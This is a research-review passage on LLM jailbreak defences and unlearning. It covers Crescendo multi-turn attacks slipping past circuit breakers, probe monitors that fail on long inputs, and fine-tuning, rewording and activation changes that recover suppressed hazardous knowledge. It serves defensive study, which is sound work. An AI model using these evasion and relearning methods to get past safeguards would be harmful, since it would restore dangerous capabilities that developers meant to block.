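An attacker doesn't need to know how a defence works if the defence's training missed a common form of attack. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B with Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that needs only text access. One language model played the attacker, making 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and another judged the replies. In each attempt, the attacker could take up to ten turns and could go back to try a different message up to ten times.

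These automated attempts succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the same model without circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% in their single-turn tests.

The difference between the two models is uncertain. Even with 200 independent attempts on each, the 95% interval for a gap of ten points would run from just above 0 to almost 20. Fewer attempts probably counted, since most of the rates for individual goals aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be if all 20 attempts had counted. The judge also sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as success. When Lu and colleagues tested X-Boundary, they measured a Crescendo success rate of only 10.0% against RR on Llama-3-8B, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers run and score the attack.

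To find out why circuit breakers failed to interrupt these replies, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful conversations by hand. To isolate the effect of context, they kept the text of the final harmful reply fixed and ran it through the model after different amounts of the preceding conversation, and after a direct request for the same material.

A small neural network, trained on single-turn exchanges, classified the representation of each token in the reply as harmful or harmless. It classified many more tokens as harmful after the blunt request than after the full conversation. The share classified as harmful tended to fall as the researchers restored earlier turns, and in four of the five conversations it fell sharply when they restored the first of them. Both versions of the model showed this pattern.

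Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message is harmful enough to move the model out of a "benign" region of representation space, so the model keeps answering. By the last turn it has all the context it needs for a harmful reply, but it still represents that reply as harmless, so it doesn't refuse and the circuit breakers don't activate.

Two further experiments tested which parts of the conversation matter. Putting the whole exchange into a single user message hardly changed the classifications, so the model doesn't seem to treat its own earlier replies differently from the same text from a user. Preventing the final reply from attending to those earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations. It made little difference in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

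Like the CodeAttack results, this is evidence against Zou and colleagues' claim that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack. A defence trained on single exchanges can therefore miss a harmful sentence at the end of a conversation, even if it blocks the same sentence in a single exchange.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier, which was trained only on single-turn exchanges, may have detected some other feature of a conversation. They also analysed only conversations in which the attack succeeded. Failed attacks might show the same drift, in which case the drift alone wouldn't explain success. A stronger test would move the representations back towards the harmful region and check whether the model then stopped complying.

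### Probes for commercial models

Long inputs are also a problem for probes that only monitor a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. They use activations that the language model has already computed, whereas having a second language model check every prompt means running that model too. The paper is meant as a case study for developers who want to use probes in production. It is evidence of serious commercial interest in reading representations, but not that any developer edits them to stop jailbreaks. Anyone can download the RR version of Llama-3-8B that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, but it is unclear whether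 any leading commercial model uses a method like RR.

### What a higher cost is worth

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV can be useful without stopping every attack, because making attacks take more work will deter some people. The attack on JBShield took 39.6 steps on average, while the best attack on RTV took 514.5, or 13 times as many.

The number of search steps per successful attack is a better measure. If the searches that found nothing for 12 requests ran to the 600-step limit, the 39.6-step average can't include them, because they alone would contribute 72 steps to it. Including them gives about 230 steps per successful attack on JBShield, compared with about 7,350 for RTV, roughly 32 times as many. With a 5% false-alarm rate, RTV would also wrongly flag 50,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

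Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers and are worth including among other defences. But the extra effort they measured for attackers was often small. With no defence, their automated search needed a median of 13 queries for a successful prompt injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard, the most resistant of the text filters they tested, the median rose to 46 and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 71%. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the filter, down from 74% to 39%.

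They also reject the comparison with cryptography, where breaking a code can require more computing power than anyone has. They don't consider a defence secure just because breaking it requires renting a cluster of processors for a day.

The effort of finding a jailbreak is a bigger obstacle when a company hosts the model, because the company can limit the number of queries and suspend an account that sends 160 variations of the same harmful request. Someone who has downloaded the weights can search for as long as they like without anyone noticing. The effort also deters fewer attackers if a jailbreak works for other people, because only the first attacker has to do the search.

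## Whether the harmful knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. They can train the model further and see whether it begins to answer harmful questions. A short training run may bring the hazardous knowledge back if the defence only suppressed it, but if the defence removed it, the training has to teach the subject from the beginning. Unlearning methods such as RMU aim to remove the knowledge, but tests suggest that most of them only suppress it.

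### How researchers test for removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal using facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose the answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should come out the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

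I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training and U is the unlearning process. The mutual information I measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

Researchers can test for remaining knowledge by trying to decode it from the model's inner layers. They can train a probe, or they can use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's representation to show which answer ranks highest. If the right answer appears, the knowledge is still there. If it doesn't, the weights may still contain it in a form that the test can't detect.

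Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a single training step can restore knowledge even after it has been completely erased from a layer's output. In a simplified version of their construction, a layer outputs z = wx, where x is the right answer, either +1 or −1. Setting w to 0 makes z zero for every question, so no classifier can recover the answer from z. But one training step with squared loss, ½(wx − x)², and a step size of 1 restores w to 1, because the earlier layers still compute x.

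The other test measures how many training steps or examples the model needs to relearn the knowledge. Any model can learn a subject eventually, so the result should be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge, but researchers seldom have one. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for one by splitting the facts into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T alone and test it on V. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, so if the model recovers V, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

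They tried this mainly on Llama-3-8B with RMU and two other unlearning methods. The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached on V after the same retraining. That percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 64%, a model with 88% of that accuracy would have recovered about 80% of the gap between guessing and the original model's score.

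A model can also appear to resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points for the RMU version and by 30 for the Adaptive RMU version. Some other versions regained little accuracy, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

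### Why public weights raise the stakes

Suppression may be enough for a model whose weights stay private, as long as prompts can't get around it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that filters on prompts and replies can't stop someone who has the weights from changing the model. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

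Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, which is an intermediate case. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes an unlearning edit that fine-tuning undoes, but the company can restore its effect by applying the edit again afterwards. Nobody can force the owner of a downloaded copy to reapply it.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also undo the suppression. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breakers that had suppressed knowledge of dual-use biology rapidly stopped working. A business that adapts a public model to its own documents could disable a safeguard by accident.

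### What earlier unlearning methods left behind

Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark correctly before RMU and 29.9% after it, not far above chance. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the logit lens also recovered little, with an accuracy of 31.8% at the best layer. But a small amount of training on unrelated text raised the model's accuracy to 61.6%, and a change to its activations, without any training, raised it to 64.7%. Neither could have taught the model much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived RMU.

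The same study included a model that had only learned to refuse questions on these subjects. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 57.0% after the same unrelated training, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal. This may be because RMU retrains only three layers and can't delete what the others store.

Black-box access was sometimes enough to recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rewording of the questions could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

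Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why the knowledge returns so quickly. Representations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. By their approximation, the share of a change that T steps of relearning reverse is

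1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the representations along the direction and c is a constant. If σ² is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a training run long enough to reverse 95% of the first change reverses only 3% of the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore confine the unlearning loss to the minor directions. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Ordinary RMU lowered its score to 28.7%, but relearning on a separate group of questions raised it to 54.6%. Their best combination scored 25.9% before relearning and only 31.6% after it, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

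Most of that gain came from the other parts of the combination. Confining RMU to minor directions, with no other change, lowered its score after relearning by less than a point. Using a different loss, similar to RR's, with an earlier technique for filtering training updates had already lowered the score to 37.2%. The formula also suggests that an attacker could get around the defence by training for longer, although Xiao and colleagues argue that updates along minor directions tend to cancel out.

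Other recent methods have made less progress. *BLADE* (2026) removed nearly all trace of the forgotten facts from a model's answers, according to a judge model, but relearning weakened its effect. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made relearning slower than older methods did, but still faster than in a model retrained without the data. Both used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that researchers first teach to a model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such tests may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes leading methods as consistently vulnerable to dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

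### Editing the parameters that store a concept

Most unlearning methods adjust weights until the output changes, without finding where the model stores the knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that looks for the stored concept and edits it directly.

The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors from its parameters, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break each of these vectors into features. It selects features that mainly promote or suppress words related to the target concept, and a person checks them. Suppose one vector contains 3 units of a feature for guns and 2 units of a feature for sport. To erase guns, PISCES replaces the 3 with a negative number, keeps the 2, and writes the rebuilt vector back into the model. It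 edits only vectors that contain a lot of the concept, because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium, from two small models. They reported each edited model's score on open questions as a percentage of the original model's score. To test relearning, they trained each edited model on text about the erased concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions.

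On Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES and RMU looked about equally good at first, with scores of 7.7% and 8.3%. Relearning raised RMU's score to 93.2% but PISCES's only to 65.4%. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores after relearning were 79.4% for RMU and 51.5% for PISCES. PISCES also did less harm to accuracy on neighbouring subjects, keeping 84% to 88% of the original.

PISCES leaves fewer traces of the erased knowledge than RMU, but still many. A model that had never learned the concepts might infer a few answers from the training text, but probably not half or more of them. One likely reason that knowledge remains is that PISCES edits only MLP layers, while attention heads may also store knowledge. PISCES also can't erase a concept that the autoencoder has not captured as clear features. It did best on concepts such as golf and baseball and less well on uranium, which is discouraging for efforts to remove knowledge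 about weapons.

### Teaching a fresh model from a suppressed one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that even perfect behaviour does not prove that knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

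When both models were trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only one. Its outputs had given no sign that it knew Korean, but its weights had retained something that made the language easier to relearn. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

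A developer could remove the unwanted knowledge by first suppressing it with ordinary unlearning, then training a new model to imitate the suppressed one, a process called distillation. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it picks up any unwanted knowledge they still reveal but not what stays hidden. In a test with arithmetic, distillation worked less well after RMU, which had left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted skill, than after a method that had left 1.3%.

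Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then restores the useful abilities. A larger α gives more protection but makes the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

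Those results come from small models with artificial tasks. On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in a model of two billion parameters but reduced its general knowledge scores by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

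Filtering the original training data keeps the model from learning the harmful knowledge, so it doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues filtered with a list of terms connected with dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version sent some of the suspect documents to a small classifier, which could approve them. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

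The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a lot of training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers expect obtaining suitable data to be the greater obstacle, because creating the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000.

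Rosati and colleagues dispute this resistance. They argue that learning speed depends on how the weights express a function as well as on what the model knows. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b. The weights (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both give 1, so a user can't tell the two models apart. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first model and about 16 for the second, so the second learns about eight times as fast at first.

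Language models also have equivalent sets of weights. After 293 training updates on WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model answered 58.5% of them correctly, compared with 68.9% for their unfiltered model. With an equivalent set of weights, the filtered model answered 69.3% correctly. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering.

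That goes further than the evidence. They compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one that hadn't been sped up, though an attacker could try to speed up either. On questions held back from training, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, with only three runs of each. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full benchmark right, so some of the filtered model's improvement may have come from getting better at taking the test. The result shows that slow relearning alone can't prove that knowledge is absent, but it doesn't show that the filtered model had the knowledge all along.

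Filtered models have a plainer weakness, which is that they can still use facts supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a scientific abstract. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

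### Unlearning aimed at jailbreaks

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, apply unlearning directly to jailbreaks. They first examined a model already defended by unlearning. In its middle layers, successful jailbreaks mostly activated parameters other than those the defence had erased, but in later layers the model came to process them much like plain harmful requests. This suggests the defence had blocked one route to the harmful answer and left others open.

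Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) repeatedly tests the model on a changing collection of jailbreaks and traces which connections contribute most to compliance. It then adjusts those connections to make refusal more likely and to move the representation towards a safe average. A further loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

On a mixed set of jailbreaks, JPU lowered the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B from 21.2% to 4.4%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B, JPU lowered it only from 16.4% to 12.2%, compared with 14.8% for circuit breakers. JPU also reduced over-refusal in both models. However, its training used requests from the same 50-request collection as this test, so the test prompts were not fully out-of-distribution.

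Despite its name, JPU trains the model to refuse, and its loss doesn't require the underlying knowledge to be removed. A low attack success rate can't show that the knowledge is gone. Wang and colleagues say future versions should cover more attacks, including ones that alter the model's parameters.

### What each approach protects against

| Approach | Main cost | Protects best against | Main weakness |
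| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | A short training run | Direct questions | Brief further training |
| PISCES | Very little, once an autoencoder exists | Direct questions, and part of relearning | Traces outside the edited features |
| Distillation after unlearning | Up to a full training run | Fast relearning | Knowledge the first model still reveals |
| Filtering | Training from scratch | Relearning, deliberate or accidental | Information in the prompt |
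| JPU | Training with repeated attacks | Jailbreak prompts | Probably changes to the weights |

A developer who hasn't yet trained a model can filter the data at little extra cost. For an existing model, editing is far cheaper than retraining, and distillation makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil its model into a cheaper one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that even successful unlearning may not be enough for models that learn well from their prompts, because users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Distilled models presumably have the same weakness as models trained on filtered data.

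All of these methods except JPU also depend on there being special knowledge to remove, and a model can fulfil many harmful requests without any. To write a threatening message to a former partner, a model needs only ordinary language and some idea of what frightens people. It needs the same abilities to write a thriller or to help the recipient describe the threats to the police.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply. They suspect that filtering works only for knowledge. In earlier work, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text were sometimes less robust to certain attacks after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of one such filtered model and found no consistent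 improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. A model will always be able to comply with requests for harassment, and with many for fraud and hate speech, so the defence has to recognise these requests as harmful and refuse them.
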